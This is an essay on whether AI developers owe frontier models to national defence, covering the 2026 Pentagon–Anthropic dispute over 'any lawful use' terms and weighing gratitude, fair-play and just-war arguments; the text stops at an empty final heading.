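# Whether AI developers owe their frontier models to national defence

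## How frontier models came to be supplied to armed forces

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude all run on such models, and their developers have increasingly sold them to the US armed forces since 2024. The terms of sale became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and the Pentagon ended the relationship.

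People arguing about that break tend to conflate two claims. The first is that developers have a civic duty to supply their models to their own country's armed forces. The second is that competition with autocratic states, especially China, justifies removing safety limits on what the armed forces may do with the models. The first claim is about whether a military gets the model at all and the second is about the conditions attached, so a person can accept one and reject the other. A drug company might owe an army its medicines in wartime without having to remove the dosage limits from the label. Someone could also consistently think that any company may decline defence work, but that a company which takes the work should add no restrictions of its own, because a rival's army will face none.

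Anthropic has acted almost as if it owed defence agencies its models but did not owe them fewer limits on use. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic agreed in talks with the Pentagon to give up most of its restrictions on military use. It kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions", in a statement quoted by Michigan Public in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Anthropic's willingness to supply Claude does not show that it accepted a duty to do so, because it could have sold Claude to the Pentagon while believing that it was free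 to refuse.

### What a military does with a frontier model

Most frontier models are large language models. Developers train them on enormous collections of text until they can reproduce the patterns of language well enough to answer questions, write code and summarise documents. With access to other software, they can also carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, and models used this way are called agents. The same model can fill in a travel form or summarise intelligence reports. A developer that wants to restrict military work therefore usually has to name the uses it objects to, since it has no separate weapons product to withhold.

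Much of the military use is office work. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform lets staff use commercial models for unclassified tasks. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, describes the platform's version of ChatGPT as support for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. More than 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months, according to the War Department's May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

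Intelligence analysis is closer to the fighting. Models read and condense more material than a human staff could get through. According to Scientific American, Claude summarised information for the Pentagon but "can't pull a trigger". Models are also used in cyber operations, for both attack and defence. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for its military customers expressly allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection.

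Armed forces also use frontier models for planning, including planning strikes. Palantir, a data-analysis company, sells the Pentagon the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets and prepare attacks on them. Claude used to be one of its components. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Stan (2026) reported the figures in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, that is a thousandfold saving in labour. However, Sankar sells this kind of product, and his figures cover only the speed of planning, not the quality of the plans.

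Sankar added that AI does not pick the targets. This matches the usual meaning of targeting support, in which software gathers and sorts information about possible targets and people decide what to attack. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack.

### Safety limits and the "any lawful use" clause

A safety limit is any technical or contractual restriction that a developer places on how its model may be used. The commercial version of Claude has both kinds. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and it runs automatic safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes step in to stop it. Its usage policy lists uses that customers agree to avoid.

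Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had far fewer technical controls. Its monitoring software recorded risk scores for users' requests, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The district court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of what the Pentagon did with the model. The two bans at the centre of the 2026 dispute therefore existed only as contract terms, but the Pentagon still wanted them removed.

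What it wanted in their place was an "any lawful use" clause, a term that lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. Officials and reporters also word it as "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes". The clause does not suspend any law. Its effect shows where the law permits something that a supplier would rather forbid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave an example when he complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its AI, a remark that SecurityWeek carried. If the law allows officials to gather such information in bulk, an "any lawful use" clause lets them use the model to do it. A contractual ban on mass surveillance may not. (Anthropic disputes parts of Michael's account of the talks.)

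The Pentagon said that a supplier that restricts lawful uses is trying "to insert itself into the chain of command" (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Amodei answered that Anthropic's bans applied to broad areas of use, not to operational decisions.

A contract that contains the clause can still include written safeguards. OpenAI accepted the clause and negotiated some protections alongside it. Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, lists the reported protections in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, though the full contract was not public when she wrote. They include restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and on directing fully autonomous weapons, which are close to the subjects of Anthropic's two limits.

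### From Project Maven to the break with Anthropic

The Maven name goes back to the first big dispute between an AI company's staff and the Pentagon. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to identify objects in drone footage with machine learning, and Google supplied part of the technology. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest. In June 2018 the company told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which was due to expire the following year. A few days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Pichai said that Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

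Other developers had their own bans, which they loosened during 2024. In January, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses but kept a ban on developing weapons. In November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon's cloud business.

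On 4 February 2025, Google ended its pledge by removing the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. In a post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in developing the technology.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept, a news site, had to sue to obtain. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. At the time, the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions.

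The Pentagon changed its mind within months. In the autumn of 2025, when the two sides were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, it told Anthropic that the company would have to drop every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers. In a memorandum setting out the department's artificial intelligence strategy (Department of War, 2026), he gave officials 180 days, until early July, to write "any lawful use" into any contract for AI services. Rosen quotes a passage from the memorandum to the effect that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

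The break with Anthropic took less than two weeks. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until five in the afternoon on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude from the military systems that already relied on it, as PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported. On 4 March the Pentagon notified Anthropic of a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier's product could be manipulated to harm national security, which bars the supplier from defence work. Anthropic sued, and the courts have so far disagreed. The California court ruled for the company in August, but an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds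 Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

Removing Claude took a little longer than the six months. On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Palantir's systems had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In his television interview on 11 October, Sankar said of Anthropic's AI, "It's already been replaced," and claimed that the change had had no operational impact. Palantir runs one of the main systems from which Claude had to be removed, so Sankar was well placed to know that it was gone, but he is a less independent witness on the operational impact.

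### Who supplies the Pentagon now

How frontier models are supplied to the armed forces depends on the network. The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and level 7 is for highly restricted classified work.

- On GenAI.mil, at level 5, staff can choose among three families of models. Google's Gemini has been there since December 2025. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government.
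- For levels 6 and 7 the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The first announcement listed seven companies, and Oracle joined later the same day, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted. xAI is on the list under another name, because SpaceX has absorbed it, a point that Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) makes in passing.
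- In actual use after Claude's removal, by Sankar's account in October, are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, together with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Open-weight models are ones that a customer can download and run on its own machines.

The list of eight includes companies that are not frontier developers. Oracle and Amazon Web Services are on it largely because they run the data centres that host other companies' models, and Reflection is a young company backed by Nvidia. An agreement to deploy a model on a classified network also does not mean that the model is in daily use there. Officials have named only ChatGPT and Grok as working replacements on the Maven system. Michael said in September that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, although he had an interest in presenting the switch as a success.

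He also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic. The War Department now says it wants to avoid "AI vendor lock", or dependence on a supplier it cannot easily replace. Anthropic is not part of this arrangement, but it still has some dealings with the government. When the district court ruled in August 2026, officials and the company were still discussing how they might work together on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time.

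## Whether developers owe their country a debt or a fair share

The companies that now supply the Pentagon with models all signed agreements to do so. People who think they had a moral duty to sign usually point to something the country has already done for them. The debt argument is that developers owe defence work in return for special help their country gave them. The fair-share argument is that everyone protected by national defence must contribute a fair share to it, whether or not they got special help.

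### The debt argument

The best-known version of the debt argument comes from Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, who published the book *The Technological Republic* in 2025. In April 2026 Palantir posted their 22-point summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, on X, where it had 32 million views within days. Their first point is that Silicon Valley could not have risen without the United States and owes it "a moral debt". They add that Silicon Valley's engineering elite has "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation".

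The summary is a list of assertions, and most of the reasoning is in the book. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*, Karp and Zamiska trace the American software industry to a partnership between government and private companies, which also paid for research behind medicines, rockets and satellites. They complain that few people in technology acknowledge this, and that the industry prefers building apps to taking on the controversy of defence work. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

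1. The United States made the rise of Silicon Valley possible, partly by paying for research that companies later built on.
2. Anyone who rises with a country's help owes that country a moral debt.
3. Consumer products do not repay the debt, because the public needs security as well ("Free email is not enough").
4. The country's security now depends on software that Silicon Valley's engineers know how to build.
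5. Therefore those engineers have an obligation to take part in national defence.

This argument applies to frontier models only if the engineers' obligation passes to their companies and supplying a model is the only way a company can meet it. The 22 points also include arguments that do not depend on a debt, such as one about a Marine who asks for a better rifle and one about adversaries who will not pause.

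Palantir has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it took on Project Maven after Google left and defence is still a large part of its business. That is a good reason to check the premises, but it does not make any of them false.

The first premise is reasonable as history. The Pentagon paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and every frontier developer depends on the internet for its training data and customers. The second premise is harder to defend.

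### What gratitude requires

The idea that benefits create a debt to one's country is at least as old as Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates imagines the laws of Athens reminding him that they raised and educated him. Modern philosophers have examined it mainly as an explanation of why citizens should obey the law. The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, listed five conditions that have to hold before someone who gets a benefit owes gratitude for it:

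- The benefactor made a special effort or sacrifice.
- The benefactor acted intentionally, voluntarily and not for disqualifying reasons, such as self-interest.
- The benefactor did not force the benefit on the recipient without justification.
- The recipient wanted it, or would have wanted it in a fit state to judge.
- The recipient did not object to getting it from that benefactor.

Simmons thought all five conditions were necessary but was not sure that they were enough together. Technology companies seem to meet three of them, since they wanted the results of public research, nobody forced the results on them, and they had no objection to the source. The other two, effort and motive, are harder to establish. Simmons pointed out that it costs a government very little to extend its services to one more person, and that taxpayers provide the money in any case. As for motive, the Pentagon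 funded computer networks for its own purposes. Simmons compared this kind of benefit to new homes that an industrialist builds for the poor only because their old homes stand where he wants a factory. The tenants may be pleased, but they owe him no gratitude. A defender of Karp and Zamiska could answer that governments also fund research because they want their citizens to prosper. But Simmons doubted that it makes sense to ascribe motives to a government at all, and if it doesn't, the debt argument can't meet the motive condition.

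However, Karp and Zamiska's argument withstands the common objection that citizens owe no thanks for government help because governments have a duty to provide it. Simmons imagines a medical student who finds an accident victim and damages his new Porsche rushing the victim to hospital. The student had a duty to help, but the victim still owes him for the repairs. Government funding for research could likewise create a debt even if the government was only doing its job.

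Even if a developer owes its country gratitude, gratitude rarely determines what it must give. The clearest exceptions are losses suffered by the benefactor. A man who burns his arms pulling someone out of a wrecked car can expect that person to pay for his treatment. Beyond such cases, Simmons thinks, the person in debt has a general duty to consider the benefactor's interests and can do so in many ways. Even if the benefactor needs a kidney machine to stay alive, finding, operating or paying for kidney machines is not necessarily the only way to repay him. By the same reasoning, a country's need for defence does not show that people who owe it something must repay it in defence work. The political theorist George Klosko (1998), in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, compares gratitude to a gift, because it would be improper for the recipient of either to specify what he should get.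 A developer could choose to repay its country with cheap medical research rather than defence work.

In 1988 the philosopher A. D. M. Walker tried to solve this problem by looking at what gratitude rules out. According to *Four Arguments Against Political Obligations from Gratitude* (Klosko 1991), Walker thought that a grateful person must show gratitude, for instance by giving thanks, and avoid harming the benefactor or acting against his interests. Walker argued that breaking the law harms the state, so people who have benefited from the state have a duty to obey the law.

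Walker's version suits a large AI developer better than it suits an ordinary citizen. Klosko objects that one person's unpaid taxes do no detectable damage to a country with a budget in the trillions. One developer's refusal could make a noticeable difference, but a company that declines to sell something usually leaves the buyer no worse off. Walker's duty would apply more clearly to a developer that switched off a model without notice while military staff were relying on it. Klosko answers that stretching "the state's interests" to cover every refusal to help would also forbid jokes about the vice president and criticism of the president's budget, since these arguably make governing harder too.

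Walker also accepted that other duties can outweigh gratitude. In his example, a committee member must vote on a proposal that would harm someone who once helped him, and he thinks the member's duty to a wider good will almost always come first. Powell, writing for the Cato Institute's site Libertarianism.org, takes this to mean that people must go against a benefactor's wishes if those wishes would perpetuate an injustice. A developer that thinks mass surveillance is seriously wrong could therefore acknowledge the debt and still refuse to let its models be used for it.

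The industry may also have already repaid the debt through taxes. Simmons observes that citizens commonly regard public services as something they buy from the government, and someone who pays full price owes the seller no gratitude. A company that grows rich on public research pays more tax than it otherwise would, so its tax can count as payment for the research as well as for ordinary services, even though a bakery that never used any public research pays the same rate. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent, an extra $1 billion of taxable profit brings the government $210 million. Whether this covers the cost of the research will vary, and a company that avoids most of its tax has a weaker claim to have repaid anything. But any shortfall would be in money, which the government could recover by raising the tax, without needing a model.

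### Which debtor and which country

Karp and Zamiska place the obligation on an engineering elite, but the Pentagon buys its models from companies, and gratitude is awkward to expect from a company. Klosko treats gratitude as partly a matter of feeling, because a grateful person acts out of regard for the benefactor, and companies have no feelings of regard. Simmons considers only what a grateful person has to do, and on that account a company might owe something. But he was uncomfortable about extending gratitude to institutions even as benefactors. He thinks that if an official makes personal sacrifices that the job does not require, the people who benefit owe their thanks to the official as a private person and not to the government.

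Founders and engineers may well owe something personally. A founder who studied at a state university and did her doctorate on a federal grant could repay the country by teaching, giving money or working in government for some years, but not with property that belongs partly to shareholders or with the labour of employees who have their own debts and opinions. The Google staff who protested against Project Maven in 2018, for example, were also part of the engineering elite.

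Companies can still have civic duties. A company can make promises, own property and weigh reasons before it acts, and governments already hold companies responsible for paying taxes and following safety rules. A company can also take unfair advantage of other people, for instance by using courts and roads without paying towards them. Duties that come from agreements or fair dealing therefore fit a company reasonably well, unlike duties that need a human body or conscience, such as military service.

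It is also hard to say which country a developer would owe. American public research helped companies all over the world, but few people would conclude that a French developer owes its models to the Pentagon. Many of the researchers who build American models were educated in other countries at those countries' expense, and Google's AI laboratory has its headquarters in London. Simmons saw it as an advantage of gratitude that it ties people to a particular benefactor. But an international company has several benefactors, and gratitude does not settle which should come first if they want different things.

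Published responses to the 22 points have questioned who owes the debt, whom they owe it to and how they should repay it. In reply to the first point, the law professor Backer (2026) wrote that everyone owes the Republic a moral debt. Pedersen, in *A Republic, If You Can Build It*, rewrote the list so that Silicon Valley owes its debt "to the world that made its rise possible" and repays it by repairing the country and the planet. Both versions of the list assume that success creates a debt, and gratitude alone gives no reason to prefer Karp and Zamiska's version to Pedersen's.

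Moynihan, in *Power without accountability*, has some sympathy with parts of the list, but he sets it beside an open letter in which former Palantir employees accused the company of violating principles meant to uphold democracy and prevent abuses of power. The letter illustrates the difference between a country and its current government. Someone can believe she owes a great deal to a democratic republic and still conclude that she should refuse what its present leaders want from her.

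### The fair-share argument

If everyone owes the country something, as Backer says, Silicon Valley's special history matters less. Karp and Zamiska come close to this view themselves when they discuss the draft. They want the United States to consider moving away from an all-volunteer force, so that it fights its next war only if "everyone shares in the risk and the cost".

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the underlying principle its modern form in 1955. He argued that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their own freedom, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls developed the idea in 1964, describing a just scheme of cooperation that benefits its members, works only if nearly everyone takes part, and requires some sacrifice from each of them. Any member could also free ride, enjoying the results without contributing,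 as long as the others carried on. Rawls thought that anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme has a duty of fair play to do their part.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle in 1974 with a story about a public address system. A man's neighbours set up loudspeakers and assign every adult, including him, one day to entertain the others with records, news and amusing stories. His turn comes after 138 days, during which he has sometimes opened his window to listen. Nozick thought the man has no duty to give up the day, since he might prefer to have neither the entertainment nor the work. In Nozick's view, people cannot simply hand out benefits and then demand something in return.

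Simmons replied that Nozick had missed the difference between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. In one of Simmons's examples, Jones refuses to help his neighbours dig a well and then takes water from it every night. Jones never agreed to the scheme, but he owes his part because he has accepted its benefits, whereas the man with the loudspeakers outside his window has only received a benefit.

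This answers Nozick's objection to the principle but makes the principle hard to apply to national defence, because an army protects everyone in its territory whether they want it or not. Simmons calls such benefits "open". He thinks that people accept an open benefit only if they take it willingly and knowingly, which includes understanding that other people's cooperation produces it and thinking it worth the burden they must take on in return. He concluded that most citizens do not meet that standard. Some developers might meet it. Simmons says that a householder who asks the police to watch his house while he is away has clearly accepted a benefit, and a developer that asks the government to help keep foreign hackers out of its systems is in much the same position.

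Klosko (1987) went further in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, arguing that some goods create obligations even for people who never accepted them. He noticed that Nozick's examples all involve things people can easily do without. In place of Nozick's loudspeakers, he described a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The territory introduces compulsory military service and long reserve duty, but one inhabitant would rather go about his business as usual. He never joined the scheme, but it keeps him alive, and Klosko thinks he obviously has a duty to take part.

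Klosko worked out the theory in a 1992 book, *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation*. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, restates its three conditions. The goods must:

1. be "worth the recipients' effort in providing them";
2. be "presumptively beneficial", meaning that one may assume they are indispensable for satisfactory lives;
3. "have benefits and burdens that are fairly distributed".

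In his 1987 article, Klosko applied the first condition to the community as a whole and required that the benefits clearly outweigh the burdens. He thought the defenders of the Alamo in 1836 could not have obliged a dissenter to stay and fight, because they had so little chance against the Mexican army. He also argued that members of a scheme that provides something indispensable may be asked to help pay for less essential things, as long as the whole package stays fair and worthwhile. On this view, disliking one weapons programme would not entitle a company to withhold part of its taxes.

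Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, thinks that someone cannot escape the duty merely by announcing that he does not want to be defended. A patient who refuses a kidney transplant is probably sincere, because he normally goes without the kidney, but a citizen who refuses national defence still benefits from it. Klosko therefore expects the objector to explain how he would cope if his refusal ended the protection. A religious pacifist who was willing to live undefended might pass this test, but a company with billions of dollars' worth of computers in a few buildings would find it difficult.

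Other philosophers are not convinced that receiving a benefit is enough. Renzo seeks a position between Simmons and Klosko, arguing that some people fail Simmons's test of acceptance only because they deceive themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* records a deeper objection: Klosko's example may be persuasive because defence is important, not because of fairness. The real principle would then be a natural duty to help supply what compatriots cannot do without, which people have even if they have received nothing first.

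These disagreements make little difference to whether an AI company operating in the United States should help pay for national defence. Klosko's conditions plausibly hold, and a company that sought out government protection would also owe a share on Simmons's account. Neither account determines what form that share should take.

### A dam with one engineer

Suppose a town of 1,000 residents will flood unless it builds a dam. The dam costs $1 million, including design and labour, and the residents agree to split the cost equally, at $1,000 each. Only one of them, an engineer, can design the sluice, the gate that controls the flow of water. The dam is indispensable and clearly worth its price, and the split is fair, so under Klosko's conditions the engineer owes $1,000, like everyone else.

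Suppose $50,000 of the budget is the normal fee for designing the sluice. If the engineer takes the job, she earns the fee and pays her $1,000. If the town claims the design as her contribution, the remaining cost is $950,000, or about $950 each. She would then give more than 50 times as much as any neighbour, whether or not she also paid towards the rest. A principle about sharing burdens fairly can hardly require that by itself. If she preferred to contribute $1,000 worth of work instead of money, she would owe one fiftieth of the design.

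Fair shares can be unequal. Simmons suggests that people should contribute in proportion to what they gain. If the engineer owns a factory that accounts for 5 percent of everything the dam would save, her share is $50,000, and she might offer the design in place of the money. But a neighbour with an equally valuable factory and no engineering skill would also owe $50,000 and would pay in cash. In the same way, a very profitable developer might owe much more towards national defence than it now pays in tax, without owing its model.

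Klosko's work on how people come to owe something specific gives defenders of the duty a better reply. An army cannot function if each soldier decides what to contribute. When an indispensable good requires that kind of coordination, he argues, the members of the scheme may decide what each person has to do. The burdens can be very unequal, since some soldiers die and others have pleasant jobs. Klosko accepts this as long as tasks are assigned fairly and for good reasons. So the town could vote to give the engineer the job. Klosko discusses a similar case, in which a country introduces a draft although volunteers could have met its needs. Citizens may argue for volunteers before the decision and campaign to change it afterwards, but they have to comply in the meantime.

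This leads from a fair share to a particular task, but only if further conditions are met. Klosko requires procedures in which people have roughly equal rights to take part. The assignment also has to be fair, which in the engineer's case probably means paying her. Klosko noted in 1987 that demands for particular kinds of work can verge on forced labour. His examples were sweeping streets and mowing lawns. He also accepts that stronger moral claims can override the obligation.

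The Pentagon has mostly bought frontier models under contract instead. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 told officials what terms to put in the contracts, but it was not a democratic decision that every developer must sign one. Congress could make such a decision, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. If the government lawfully ordered a developer to supply a model, Klosko's argument would give the developer a serious reason to comply. It gives much less support to the view that the developer already has a duty to supply one.

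Many people will still feel that the engineer ought to design the sluice even if nobody has voted on it, because the town will flood without her. If they are right, it is because someone who alone can prevent a disaster, without unreasonable sacrifice, ought to do it. This duty doesn't depend on her having enjoyed the town's protection, since an engineer who arrived yesterday as a visitor would have just as much reason to help. Whether a frontier developer is in the same position depends partly on what else the armed forces can use. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it could turn to three other frontier developers. If the town had four engineers, no single one of them would have to take the job, though all four would share the blame if none did.

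## Whether developers must help protect soldiers and democratic institutions

Two arguments for supplying frontier models to the armed forces are based on developers' ability to help rather than on benefits they have received, as is the engineer's duty to save the town. The first is that better technology might save soldiers' lives. The second is that democratic institutions may need advanced AI to defend themselves.

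### The principle of unnecessary risk

The philosopher Bradley Strawser set out the best-known version of the argument about soldiers in "Moral Predators", a 2010 paper on drones. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes its central idea, the principle of unnecessary risk. Other things being equal, anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must avoid exposing that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, compares this to bomb disposal, where a police department would be wrong to send a person to defuse a bomb if it had a robot for the job.

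The duty to use a safer technology therefore has three conditions:

- The action is just.
- The technology can do the job without a significant loss of capability.
- Using it does not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse.

Strawser concluded that a military that can meet these conditions with drones must use them in place of crewed aircraft.

Some uses of frontier models fit the principle well. A model that summarizes intelligence reports might help warn a patrol about an ambush, and one that plans supply routes might keep convoys off mined roads. But much of the work on GenAI.mil is paperwork, which rarely affects anyone's safety. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans also has no obvious connection to soldiers' safety, so the principle gives little reason to lift it.

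The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is different, because a weapon that needs no operator could take a soldier's place. But Strawser himself thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override his principle. He told UConn Today, in *Zeroing in on Drones*, "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible."

The philosopher Erich Riesen thinks Strawser should have gone further. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), he argues that soldiers also need protection from trauma and guilt, and that autonomous weapons would reduce both because fewer people would have to decide whether to kill. He would require the weapons to follow the laws of war at least as well as human-controlled systems do on average. When the weapons made mistakes, some of the blame would move from young soldiers to governments and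 the companies that built the weapons, and Riesen thinks they should bear it. A developer that will share the blame for a wrongful death has good reason to ask how the military will use its model and to care about restrictions on that use.

### From the commander to the supplier

Strawser's principle applies to people who give orders, so it doesn't cover developers. Karp and Zamiska try to include suppliers with their example of a US Marine who asks for a better rifle. "We should build it", they write, "and the same goes for software." If "we" means the country, the government must find someone to make the rifle, and it can pay a willing manufacturer. A particular company has a duty to make it only if some further premise is true, such as that no other company can make it, or that anyone able to make it must do so when asked.

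How much a refusal endangers soldiers depends on what they can use instead. Suppose a convoy has a 4 percent chance of being ambushed, and one developer's route-planning model would cut this to 2 percent. If a rival's model would cut it to 2.5 percent, the first developer's refusal raises the risk by half a percentage point, compared with two points if there were no rival. Half a point still matters to the people in the convoy, but the case for a duty to help is much weaker than it would be if they had no alternative.

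The Marine is also an awkward comparison for the 2026 dispute, because Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude as long as its two limits applied. A closer comparison would be a manufacturer that sells the Marine a rifle on condition that it not be used for certain purposes. Such a condition could still lead to deaths if an officer delayed an urgent task because he was unsure whether the restriction covered it. Strawser's principle therefore gives a supplier a good reason to write its limits narrowly and clearly, and to settle doubtful cases before an operation starts.

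### When safety for soldiers costs civilians

A technology can also protect soldiers by moving the danger to someone else. The sociologist Martin Shaw called this "risk transfer". Olsthoorn's example is the Kosovo War of 1999, in which NATO's bombing killed about 500 civilians and no one on NATO's side was killed. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. Michael Walzer, who wrote *Just and Unjust Wars*, argues that soldiers must try to reduce harm to civilians even at some risk to themselves.

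Using drones can sometimes make both soldiers and civilians safer. A drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft, which gives its operators a better view of who is on the ground. Olsthoorn thinks it would make little sense to send a pilot instead if this endangered both the pilot and the civilians.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, work out when an unequal reduction in risk is fair. They build on an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. The table gives that starting point and three ways of changing it.

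| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Some people worse off | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal, but nobody worse off | No risk for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Simpson and Müller reject a policy that saves more lives than an equal reduction in risk but does so by multiplying the risk to a million people by five. They accept an unequal reduction that leaves everyone safer than before, if no equal reduction would save as many lives. They therefore require that weapons that fight without soldiers expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and to as little risk as the technology allows.

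A model that helps to choose targets should have to meet the same conditions. Whether it does depends on how reliable it is and how many more attacks it makes possible. If better planning halved the number of civilians killed per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Jenkins answers a similar worry about drones by pointing out that easier intervention is sometimes good, as it would have been during the Rwandan genocide in 1994. Riesen replies that the same complaint applies to any technology that makes fighting safer. Neither reply removes the worry, since a problem that many technologies share is still a problem, but they make it a question of evidence that has to be settled case by case.

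### The natural duty of justice

The argument about democratic institutions has its philosophical basis in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls held that people have some duties simply as people, whatever they have promised or received. He called these natural duties, and the most important for politics is the duty of justice. Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, quotes his definition, which has two parts:

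1. People must support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us".
2. People must help to create just arrangements that do not exist yet, "at least when this can be done without too much cost to ourselves".

Rawls attached the cost proviso only to the second part of the duty, which is to help establish just institutions where they don't yet exist. Where they already exist, everyone has a duty "to do his part in the existing scheme". For a company, that plainly includes paying taxes and obeying the law. It is less clear that it includes selling a particular product to the army if no law requires the sale. A developer could reasonably regard voluntary help as closer to the second part, in which case the cost to itself matters.

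Financial loss would rarely justify a developer's refusal to help, since the Pentagon pays for its models and Anthropic lost business by refusing. A developer would have a stronger reason to refuse if its managers and staff believed the work was gravely wrong. Helping might also lead researchers to leave or make the company a target for foreign attacks. These risks and objections depend on the job, so a developer might have to accept one defence contract and be free to decline another.

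Rawls's duty also faces what Waldron calls the "special allegiance" objection. If people must support institutions because they are just, then a New Zealander must support France's just institutions as well as New Zealand's. Waldron answers that some duties do extend to other countries' institutions. French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour in 1985, and French officials then obstructed the New Zealand courts. Waldron thinks the officials were wrong to undermine a fair system of justice, even though they had never agreed to obey New Zealand law or lived under its protection.

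This argument does not establish a duty to arm one's own country. Declining to sell a model to an army is very different from obstructing a court. If developers should help an institution because it is just, an American developer has a similar reason to help other just democracies. Some supporters of defence work would accept that, because they want democracies as a group to stay ahead of autocratic states.

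### What the companies have said

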